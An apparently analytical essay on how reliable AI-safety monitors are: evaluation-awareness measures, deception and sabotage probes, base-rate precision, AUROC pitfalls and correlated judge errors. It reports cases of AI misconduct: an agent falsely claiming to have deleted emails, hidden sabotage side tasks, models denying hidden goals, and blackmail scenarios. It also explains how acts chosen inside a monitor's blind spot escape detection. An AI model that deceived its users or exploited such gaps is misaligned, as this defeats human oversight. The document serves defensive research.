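The any-token rule produced one of the best-known results from NLAs, that Claude Opus 4.6 often recognises a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the rule to 50 random tokens per transcript, on seven alignment evaluations, nine capability evaluations and several kinds of ordinary use. On ten of the evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were classed as showing awareness of a test. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in any transcript.

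Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% on ordinary conversations from Claude.ai. The rate for the control transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was 2 of 50, or 4%. Setting 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰ equal to each rate and solving for p gives the share of descriptions that would produce that rate.

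| Transcripts | Flagged, 50 tokens (measured) | Implied share of descriptions | Flagged if 10 tokens | Flagged if 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | under 1% | under 0.02% | under 0.2% | under 4% |
| Claude Code | 4% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 15% |
| Destructive coding | 16% | 0.35% | 3.4% | 50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 26% | 0.60% | 5.8% | 70% |

The implied shares of flagged descriptions are all tiny. Even on SWE-bench Verified, if flags are independent, a false positive rate of about 0.6% per description (1 in 170) would be enough to make a quarter of the transcripts count as aware, with no actual awareness in any of them.

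### Where the grader's errors must lie

The grader agreed with the researchers' labels on 97% of 186 descriptions, so it disagreed on five or six. If the 3% were false alarms spread at random over all descriptions, the any-token rule would flag 78% of harmless transcripts. That would be 39 of the 50 Claude Code transcripts, but the grader flagged two.

The two figures are compatible if most of the disagreements were misses. A miss can't cause a false alarm, and it has a limited effect on the measured rate under the any-token rule. For example, if the grader overlooked a fifth of the descriptions that show awareness on SWE-bench Verified, the measured rate would fall from 26% to about 21%.

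The other possibility is that the grader does raise false alarms, but on a kind of description that ordinary coding rarely produces. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the hardest part of designing the grader was separating descriptions that refer to a test from ones that only describe a task's format or subject. For example, "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", which names a science benchmark, counts as aware, but a description of an Indian chemistry exam format does not. The two flagged Claude Code transcripts include talk of designing evaluations, which fits this explanation.

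The difference matters because evaluations are full of exam questions and benchmark formats. The 4% from Claude Code is a reasonable noise floor for ordinary coding, though 50 transcripts are too few to estimate it precisely. If the grader makes more mistakes on text that resembles an exam, the noise floor for an exam should be higher. With a false positive rate of 0.5% per description, it would be 22%. A better control would be text that looks like a test but gives the model no reason to think it is one, such as a student asking for help with past exam papers.

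Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran two further checks, one of which addresses this problem better than the other. In the first, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice question about a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise. But this rewriting also removes the exam format, so it would reduce the grader's false alarms along with any real awareness.

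In the second check, they kept the prompts the same and changed the model's activations. They computed the difference between activations on a prompt saying the model is being tested and on a matched prompt without that statement, then added or subtracted this difference while the model responded. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose when they added the difference and fell when they subtracted it. The exam format stayed the same, so false alarms caused by the format alone can't easily explain the change. This is good evidence that the measure responds to something in the model, but it doesn't show how much of the 26% was there before the intervention.

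### The blackmail evaluation

The NLA measure clearly missed awareness of being tested in one evaluation. The evaluation checks whether a model resorts to blackmail after learning that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In some transcripts the model wrote explicitly that the scenario looked like a test, yet the NLA measure detected awareness in fewer transcripts than a grader that only read the text.

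Sampling is part of the explanation. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, and the remark about a test took up only a small part. Suppose a response has 4,000 tokens and the remark takes up 40, or 1%. By the formula used at the start for the false alarm rate, a random sample of 50 tokens has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 40, so it would miss such a remark more than half the time.

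Reading more tokens would not be enough, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that even descriptions of tokens right next to the remark did not express awareness. If one in ten descriptions of tokens within the remark expressed awareness, reading 50 random tokens would have about a 5% chance of detecting it. Reading all 4,000 tokens would probably detect it, but at the false positive rate implied by the Claude Code transcripts, the any-token rule would also flag 96% of harmless responses of that length. Reading every token would also take a lot of compute, since an NLA for a Claude model generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes.

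An auditor can find remarks the model makes openly by reading the transcript. An equally brief thought that never appears in the text is harder to find, because the auditor doesn't know which tokens to read.

### A relative measure

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their measure is not calibrated, so a rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in an evaluation 20% of the time. They also call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary, and the table of implied rates shows how much the choice of 50 tokens matters. With the same model and NLA, SWE-bench Verified would have a rate of about 6% at 10 tokens per transcript and about 70% at 200.

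They recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. The arithmetic supports this up to a point, because under independence the order of the rows in the table is the same whether the auditor reads 10, 50 or 200 tokens. But the blackmail evaluation shows that response length can distort a comparison. If a response contains a 40-token remark, 50 randomly chosen tokens would almost certainly include part of it when the response is 400 tokens long, but probably wouldn't when it is 4,000. Two evaluations could have different rates just because the model writes more in one of them. Comparing the same prompts with and without a change to the activations largely avoids this problem, provided the change doesn't affect response length much.

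## How far can a flag be trusted when its target is rare?

An aggregation rule gives one verdict per transcript, and researchers can measure the recall and false positive rate (FPR) of those verdicts. But the probability that a flag is right also depends on the base rate. If only a few transcripts in a million contain what a probe is meant to detect, nearly all of its flags will be false alarms, even if the probe performs extremely well on a test set.

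### From error rates to precision

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. The tool correctly flags a share b × r of all transcripts and wrongly flags a share (1 − b) × f. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence.

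Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains deception, and a probe has a recall of 95% and an FPR of 1%. In a million transcripts, 100 are deceptive and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only 0.94% of its 10,094 flags are therefore right. For half the flags to be right, the probe could raise only 95 false alarms, so its FPR would have to fall to about 0.01%.

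The table gives the precision of a tool with a recall of 95%.

| Base rate | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 49% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.7% | 49% |

Better recall hardly helps in the bottom row. If the probe caught all 100 deceptive transcripts, its precision at an FPR of 1% would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%.

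A flag from this probe is still informative because it raises the probability of deception from 0.01% to 0.94%, which may be enough to justify a second check that takes more work. If the probe doesn't flag anything, the probability falls to about 0.0005%, though it was already very low.

The same arithmetic applies to security tools. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector for malicious software packages. On PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, it produced an average of 2.48 correct alerts and 2.18 false ones a day at an FPR of 0.1%, a precision of 53%. At a large software company, a looser threshold produced 46 alerts in 37 days. The company's packages were not attacked in that time, so all 46 alerts were false, yet the detector's accuracy was 97.12%. Reviewing the alerts took only a few minutes a day, so the workload was manageable even with a precision of zero.

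### Searching a dictionary of latents

An auditor who searches an SAE for latents about deception also has a rare target, because almost all latents are about something else. If 10 of a dictionary's 65,536 latents are relevant, and a language model judges from each label whether the latent concerns deception with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1%, the search returns 9 relevant latents and 655 irrelevant ones, a precision of 1.4%. For half the hits to be relevant, the search could wrongly accept only about one in 7,300 irrelevant latents. If the dictionary had a million latents and still only 10 relevant ones, the same search would return about 10,000 false hits.

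Some false hits occur because the language model misclassifies an accurate label, and a better model would remove these. Others occur because a label mentions deception but describes its latent wrongly. If half the labels in the dictionary are poor and one in 100 of those mentions deception, those labels alone produce about 330 false hits, however well the model classifies them.

The auditor could ignore the labels and look for latents that fire on suspicious transcripts but not on ordinary ones. But a search through enough latents will find some that fit by chance, which is known as the multiple comparisons problem. For example, if every latent fired at random on half of all transcripts, a given latent would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of firing on all of five suspicious transcripts and none of five ordinary ones. Among 65,536 latents, about 64 would separate the two groups perfectly without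 having anything to do with deception.

Testing those 64 latents on ten new transcripts would almost certainly eliminate all of them, while a latent that does track deception should usually pass. This test requires transcripts that were not used to choose the latents. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) likewise tested their SAE probes on separate data. Their probes use the 1,024 latents whose average strength differs most between positive and negative examples, sometimes with only one positive example.

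### Why AUROC hides the problem

AUROC is a detector's average recall across all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Rates below 1% get only a hundredth of the weight in that average, and rates below 0.01% get only a ten-thousandth. AUROC is therefore a poor measure of how well a detector performs at the low false positive rates that matter when the target is rare.

Two invented detectors show how misleading it can be:

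| How the scores are distributed | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Every true case scores above 98% of negative cases and below the other 2% | 0.98 | 0% |
| 90% of true cases score above every negative case, and the rest score like random negative cases | 0.95 | 90% |

The detector with the lower AUROC is far better for a rare target.

AUROC suits some research questions. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it as the main measure because the aim is to find out how well a model's activations separate truth from deception, regardless of threshold. The paper acknowledges that a deployed lie detector would need a strict limit on false positives.

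A change in training can raise a probe's AUROC but lower its recall at a low FPR. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to recognise spam emails, using one to ten positive examples, and tested them on text messages. Training with many negative examples, instead of equal numbers of positive and negative examples, raised the average AUROC of the best probes by 0.012 but lowered their recall at an FPR of 1% by about 3 percentage points.

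In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap between the two measures. They had language models carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, under pressures such as a corrupted file or a conflicting order from someone in authority. A judge model then checked what each agent told the user against the record of its actions. One agent used up its query quota without deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads.

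Zhang and colleagues tested whether linear probes could detect such reports. They replayed transcripts from Google's Gemini models through GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller open model, and trained the probes on its activations. They scored each trajectory, or complete run of a task, by its highest token score. One probe targets falsification, an explicit claim that the record contradicts. A combined detector also covers concealment and evasive wording.

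| | Falsification probe | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive trajectories in the test | 37 | 39 |
| AUROC | 0.979 | 0.943 |
| Detected at 5% FPR | 100% | 74.4% |
| Detected at 2% FPR | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| Detected at 1% FPR | 18.9% | 17.9% |

The falsification probe has an AUROC of 0.979, but at an FPR of 1% it detects only 7 of 37 cases. For a rare target, a stricter threshold improves precision only if it reduces false alarms by a larger factor than it reduces recall. Lowering this probe's FPR from 2% to 1% cuts its recall by two thirds, so precision would fall. These recall figures are rough because there are only 37 positive cases.

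The table also mixes units, since the FPR is a share of turns while the recall is a share of trajectories, which average 16 turns. A probe with an AUROC of 0.979 over trajectories can flag at most about 3% of honest trajectories at a threshold where it detects only 18.9% of deceptive ones. If false alarms were independent, an FPR of 1% per turn would mean a false alarm in about 15% of honest trajectories. The gap suggests that false alarms cluster in a few trajectories or that the turns used to set the threshold were unusually difficult.

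Base rates in the benchmark also vary widely between models. Among trajectories with a clear verdict, the judge found deception in 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's and none of Claude Opus 5's. If the combined detector caught 35.9% of deceptive trajectories from any model and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones, its flags would be right 86% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 24% for GPT-6 Astra and never for Claude Opus 5. The tasks are designed to put pressure on the agents, so base rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

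### Probes and text-reading monitors at the same false positive rate

The main alternative to a probe is a monitor that reads the agent's transcript. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared the two at a fixed false positive rate in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the model states something it believes to be false, and tested the probes on agents doing computer tasks. Some of the agents were also told to carry out a hidden side task.

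After each step, the researchers added the question "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" and ran the probe on two prepared answers, "Yes." and "No." They used the difference between the two scores as the probe's result for that step. The monitors were language models that read the transcript without the agent's private reasoning and rated each step's suspiciousness from 0 to 100. The table shows results for one agent, Qwen3.5-397B, on a set of tasks called BashArena.

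| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 0.980 | 73% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.976 | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-397B monitoring itself | 0.957 | 42% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.937 | No usable threshold |

The probe and Claude Haiku 5.5 have almost the same AUROC, but the probe catches twice as many sabotage steps. Haiku also has a higher AUROC than the self-monitor but a lower recall, so ranking those two monitors by AUROC would have put them in the wrong order for this purpose.

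No threshold keeps GPT-6.1 Sol's false positive rate at or below 1%, because too many harmless steps share its highest score. Across the three agents tested on BashArena, 4.6% to 11.9% of harmless steps either scored 100 or led the provider to block the request, and the researchers counted a block as maximum suspicion. The poor result is therefore partly due to the provider's safety filters, which makes it weaker evidence of how well a language model can spot sabotage by reading.

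On BashArena, the probe also had the highest recall for the other two agents. Its lead was less consistent on 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a second set of sabotage tasks. There the best probe flagged 73% of sabotage steps by Qwen3.5-397B, compared with 30% for the self-monitor. When the agent was Kimi K3, however, GPT-6.1 Sol beat the best probe by 65.1% to 64.5%. Probes seem to be competitive with text-reading monitors at a low FPR, and often better.

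A stricter threshold is worthwhile for these probes. On SHADE-Arena, lowering the FPR from 2% to 1% reduced the best probe's recall on Qwen3.5-397B only from 83% to 73%, so its precision on a rare target would be about 1.75 times as high.

The recall figures are probably somewhat too high. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same steps they used to measure recall, so the FPR on new episodes may not stay at 1%. For BashArena, they chose a question about a hidden side task because vaguer questions caused more false positives in long episodes, but that question may not suit other kinds of misbehaviour. The FPR also applies to single steps, and episodes by Qwen3.5-397B averaged 66 steps. If errors were independent, a 1% FPR would produce a false alarm in about half of honest episodes of that length. The researchers say that false positives may be a challenge in realistic use.

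Recall can depend heavily on how the threshold is set, as an earlier result on deception probes shows. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported a recall of at least 96% at an FPR of 1% in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, recall fell to 73.2%. This is close to the 73% for the FIBS probe, but the two tests are too different to compare directly.

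### From a balanced test to real use

Researchers often test with similar numbers of positive and negative cases. Tyagi and Heimersheim used equal numbers, although they study misalignment so rare that only a handful of examples exist. A balanced test is a sensible way to measure recall and FPR, since recall depends only on the positive cases and FPR only on the negative ones. Precision depends on the mix of the two, so precision on a balanced test is a poor guide to precision in use.

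The BashArena comparison with Claude Haiku 5.5 used 23,253 sabotage steps and 27,723 harmless ones. With a recall of 73% and an FPR of 1%, the best probe makes about 17,000 correct flags and 277 false ones, a precision of 98.4%. To estimate its precision in use, each kind of step needs a weight that restores its real frequency:

1. Find the number of negative cases per positive case in the test. Here it is 27,723 / 23,253, or about 1.19.
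2. Find the same ratio in use. If one step in 10,000 is sabotage, it is 9,999.
3. Divide the second ratio by the first. The result is about 8,400, so each harmless step in the test stands for 8,400 in use.
4. Multiply the false flags by this weight and recalculate. The 277 false flags become 2.3 million, against 17,000 correct ones, and precision falls to 0.7%.

At this base rate, about 0.35% of Claude Haiku 5.5's flags would be right. The probe's flags would be right twice as often, but more than 99% of them would still be wrong.

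Re-weighting corrects the proportions of the two kinds of case but assumes that the test cases of each kind resemble those in use. Harmless cases can vary greatly in difficulty. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests a probe for requests to help with cyberattacks. The probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of harmless security questions and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about security. If security questions made up 1% of harmless traffic and ordinary coding prompts the rest, the overall FPR would be 0.76%. On a service for security professionals where they made up 20%, it would be 1.9%. If attacks were equally rare on both services, the probe's precision at the same threshold would be less than half as high on the second.

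Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones can be harder still to classify. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports that even the better probes in its tests blocked 9 to 18 of 70 harmless requests (13% to 26%) on the same topics as harmful ones. This shows that the probes respond partly to topic. The rate can't be used to estimate the FPR on real traffic, where such requests may be uncommon.

The positive cases used to test a tool may also differ from those that occur in use. Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on models told to lie and on models trained to lie about a hidden behaviour. For two kinds of probe and a detector based on the model's output probabilities, median balanced accuracy was 81% to 85% on prompted lies and 50% to 65% on trained ones. A balanced accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing, so a flag at that level doesn't change the probability of a lie. Hollinsworth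 and colleagues later tested their own probes on eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, and reached AUROCs above 0.90 on five. That suggests better probes can recover some of the lost performance.

Rarity also affects how to weigh false alarms against misses. The Gemini researchers chose their threshold by weighting a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a percentage point of missed attacks, citing the rarity of attacks as one reason. But if one request in 10,000 is an attack, a point of false alarms affects 9,999 times as many requests as a point of misses. At that base rate, a weight of ten means treating one missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as one false alarm, which may well be reasonable for a serious attack.

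All of these calculations need a base rate, and for something like deception nobody knows it. In principle, a user can estimate it from the share of transcripts that the tool flags, q, by rearranging the terms of the precision formula:

b = (q − f) / (r − f).

When a target is rare, estimating how common it is from the share of transcripts flagged requires an extremely precise false positive rate (FPR). The probe in the first example, with a recall of 95% and an FPR of 1%, flags 1.009% of transcripts when one in 10,000 is deceptive. It would flag the same share if no transcript were deceptive and its FPR were 1.009%. Unless the user knows the FPR to within a few thousandths of a percentage point, they can't tell from the flagged share whether any transcripts are deceptive.

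## What changes when errors share a cause or can be exploited?

Suppose a tool has a measured error rate of 5%, meaning it misses 5% of the acts it is meant to catch, and a model commits three of them. With that same error rate, the chance that all three escape detection is 0.0125% if the misses are independent of each other and 5% if they all come from one gap in the tool's coverage. If the model can choose acts that fall inside the gap, the chance can reach 100%.

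The earlier calculations for whole transcripts treated errors as independent. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that language models often make the same mistakes, and that more accurate models tend to share more of them. There is less evidence on whether probes and text-reading monitors miss the same cases, but the evidence so far is more encouraging.

### Fifty readings that count as five

Two readings have correlated errors if they are wrong together more often than chance would predict. If each is wrong with probability p, the correlation is

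r = (P(both wrong) − p²) / (p × (1 − p)).

The correlation r between two readings' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the readings are always wrong together. For example, two readings that are each wrong 10% of the time would both be wrong 1% of the time if their errors were independent. If they are both wrong 2.8% of the time, r is 0.2.

Correlation limits how much an average can improve on a single reading. Suppose each of n readings has an error with variance σ², and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their sum is nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ², so the variance of their average is

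(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

An average of m independent readings has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of readings:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the errors on any two tokens have a correlation of r = 0.2, 50 tokens are equivalent to only 50/(1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 4.6, independent ones. Reading more tokens hardly helps, because this effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 5 here.

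| Readings | r = 0.01 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 34 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 83 | 4.96 | 1.8 |
| Upper limit | 100 | 5 | 1.8 |

The effective number applies to averages. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) warns that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. Correlation also affects rules that count flags differently from how it affects averages. The next table uses the earlier tool, which flags 1% of tokens in harmless transcripts and 10% in transcripts with the property. In the correlated columns, each transcript has its own flag rate, drawn from a beta distribution that keeps those averages and gives a correlation of 0.2 between tokens.

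| Flags required among 50 tokens | Harmless transcripts flagged, independent | Harmless transcripts flagged, r = 0.2 | Transcripts with the property flagged, independent | Transcripts with the property flagged, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.5% | 10% | 99.5% | 67% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 5% | 89% | 46% |

When false alarms are correlated, they are concentrated in fewer transcripts. The one-flag rule therefore wrongly flags fewer transcripts than it would if errors were independent, while the three-flag rule wrongly flags almost four times as many. Both rules also detect far fewer of the transcripts that have the property, because some of those transcripts now produce hardly any flags. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* may be a real example of this clustering, since it wrongly flagged far fewer honest trajectories than it would have with independent errors.

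### Where shared errors come from

Neighbouring tokens share a context, so whatever disturbs one reading is likely to disturb the next. *Latent Undertow* (2026) describes how a typo sharply changes the activation at its own token, with the disturbance fading over the next handful of tokens. A single typo can therefore make all the probe readings from that stretch wrong. The paper cites an estimate that over 40% of real inputs contain typos or grammatical errors. Spacing the readings out would help here, but not when the cause covers the whole transcript, such as an exam format that a grader mistakes for awareness of a test.

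A gap in an SAE's dictionary affects every input that falls into it. For example, Chanin and colleagues found that a "starts with S" latent did not activate on "short". A second SAE might have different gaps. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of their features when trained with different seeds.

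That figure overstates the diversity, because the latents that do reappear matter most, as Gerasimov and colleagues found. The sparsity penalty also pushes every SAE toward absorption, so a second SAE may also fail on "short". A linear probe is a better check because it classifies that word correctly.

Tools trained on the same data can also share its gaps. If a dataset contains no examples of one kind of deception, every probe trained on it may miss that kind. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) reports almost independent errors among classifiers trained on separate data and separate features. Its measure of dependence was around 0.01, compared with 0.24 for classifiers with 60% accuracy and identical errors, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.04. But according to *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*, each classifier may become less accurate when it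 trains on only part of the data, which can cancel the benefit of combining them.

Automated feature descriptions have another weak point. One language model writes the description and another grades it, so a wrong description can pass if both have the same misconception. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in question answering in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose answers, including mistakes, were similar to their own. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions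 of the questions (51% against 41%).

A more capable judge is not always safer. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), a frontier model praised a bug in a program that handles intervals. When asked to solve the same task, it succeeded once in three attempts and made variants of the same mistake. A smaller, cheaper model solved the task every time and didn't make the frontier model's error when judging. The paper recommends testing in advance whether a judge can solve the task, which costs 3 to 15 pence per judge. A similar test for feature descriptions could use latents whose triggers researchers already know.

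### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 349 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

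Part of the overlap in errors comes from the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. On a test of Colombian law, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Whether the overlap comes from the models or the questions makes little difference to someone relying on several models to catch one another's mistakes.

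Shared errors make agreement much weaker evidence than it seems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges.

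Kohli counts the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and the sample deliberately includes many items on which people disagree. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings. But Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy to shared difficulty, and the effective number was also about two when the task was to choose the better of two replies.

Hossain and colleagues tested newer models on that kind of task, using 400 pairs of replies from a benchmark called RewardBench.

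| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Effective judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All 11 models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models in the third row come from three different companies, yet they err together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. When one of them is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time. Adding weaker models raises the effective number of judges but doesn't produce the most accurate vote, because the weaker models add their own errors. The panel of three is the best choice for accuracy alone, but a judge of another kind would be more useful for checking whether the panel misses errors its members share.

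*C2-Faith* (2026), however, tested whether three models acting as judges notice errors inserted into chains of reasoning, and found little overlap between their failures. It suggests that combining the models could raise detection above 98%. But one of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrongly flagged 29.6% of unaltered chains, so flagging a chain whenever any judge does would give a false-alarm rate at least that high.

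### Do probes and text monitors miss the same cases?

A probe reads activations and a text monitor reads words, so we have some reason to expect them to fail on different cases. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect harmful exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared it with two language models trained to do the same from text. On about 7,000 exchanges from safety testing, the rank correlation between the scores of the probe and the larger text classifier was lower than the correlation between the scores of the two text classifiers.

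The probe and both text classifiers learned from the same distribution of examples, so a tool's input can matter even when tools share training data. Combining the probe with the larger text classifier also stopped more harmful exchanges than combining the two text classifiers, while refusing the same share of ordinary conversations. The researchers tuned the combination weights on the test data, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights did almost as well.

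A rank correlation doesn't show how many cases both tools miss. Results from Hollinsworth and colleagues do put a lower limit on the cases that only one of them misses. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent and a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a Kimi K3 monitor that read the transcript. So at least a quarter of all sabotage steps got past the text monitor but not the probe. The comparison doesn't show how many of the probe's misses the text monitor would have caught.

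*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* provides indirect evidence that a probe and a language model can make different errors. In one test, a probe handled the prompts on which it was confident and passed the rest, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either alone, although the error bars were wide. The combination could beat Gemini only if the probe was right on some prompts that Gemini would have got wrong.

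In 2025, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* left open whether some dangerous states are visible only in a model's activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues have since constructed such a case. Two models deny having a hidden goal in the same words, but the denial is true for only one of them. A monitor that reads only the text cannot tell the models apart, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

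Models developed in China often give false answers to politically sensitive questions. A text monitor with similar training would probably accept those answers, so adding more monitors of that kind would not help. In tests on these questions, the probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model.

### Random, systematic and selected misses

The table extends the opening example to ten acts. The row for partly shared misses uses the same beta distribution as before, now with an average miss rate of 5%.

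| Why the tool misses acts | One act escapes | All three escape | All ten escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chance | 5% | 0.0125% | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| Partly shared causes (r = 0.2) | 5% | 0.44% | 0.012% |
| One fixed gap that covers all the acts or none | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| The actor chooses acts inside the gap | up to 100% | up to 100% | up to 100% |

People tend to use the calculation in the first row when they argue that a model can't misbehave repeatedly without being caught. It is reasonable if the acts are varied and the tool's misses are random. But a model that misbehaves repeatedly is likely to do so in much the same way each time, which is closer to the third row. For example, ten fabricated citations may amount to one test of whether the tool can recognise them.

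The last row applies only if the actor knows where the gap is and can achieve its aim with acts inside it. If the actor has to guess, the tool catches its first attempt 95% of the time, so its chance of success depends largely on whether it can try again without consequences. The Gemini researchers acknowledge that their improved probes do little against people who adapt their requests to the detector.

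Selection can happen without an adversary. If a text monitor stops most harmful acts before a probe checks them, the probe checks only the acts the monitor missed. Suppose each tool alone would miss 5% of all harmful acts. The probe would miss 5% of the remaining acts if the two tools' errors were independent, 24% if the errors had a correlation of r = 0.2, and 58% if r = 0.56. Training a model against a detector can also act as selection, because it rewards whatever the detector fails to flag.

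An average error rate gives little protection in these cases because it depends on the mix of acts in the test. If the test contains several kinds of act, the average is

average miss rate = s₁m₁ + s₂m₂ + …,

where each s is one kind's share of the test and each m is the tool's miss rate on that kind. Selection changes the shares. If only the worst kind is left, the miss rate becomes the largest m.

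The miss rate m on any kind is at most the average miss rate divided by that kind's share of the test, because the misses on one kind can't exceed the total. If the average is 5%, the tool can miss at most 10% of a kind that makes up half the test, but up to 50% of a kind that makes up a tenth. It could miss every case of a kind that makes up 5% or less of the test, or that the test leaves out.

### Miss rates by subgroup

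One alternative is to report the miss rate for each kind of case and judge the tool by the highest. The Gemini researchers did this for requests to help with cyberattacks, testing short requests, conversations that became harmful over several turns, and requests hidden in very long prompts full of code. The overall error in the table also includes other tests, and it gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

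| Detector | Overall error | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 2.0% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% |
| Redesigned attention probe | 2.6% | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% |
| Standard attention probe | 3.5% | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 6.2% | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% |

The standard attention probe has an overall error of 3.5% but misses nearly nine in ten long attacks. The first two columns of figures don't show this weakness. After finding it, the researchers redesigned the probe to take the highest score from short windows of text, so the rest of a long prompt can't dilute the signal. The redesigned probe misses only 3% of long attacks.

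*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports a similar gap in a test of medical AI agents. A benchmark's own grader detected 91% of deliberately inserted faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. Among 587 unaltered runs that the grader had accepted, another checker found nine in which the agent never looked up the laboratory result it needed.

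Subgroup rates cover only the subgroups someone thought to test, and the important division may not be obvious. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal only when its instructions said that the user was a business customer. Their probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, but flagged only 2% of the same kind of denial when the instructions described a free user. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal with free users, in which case the probe is not making a mistake. But an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would still have little chance of finding the goal.

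Low average correlation between tools doesn't rule out a subgroup gap either. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable.

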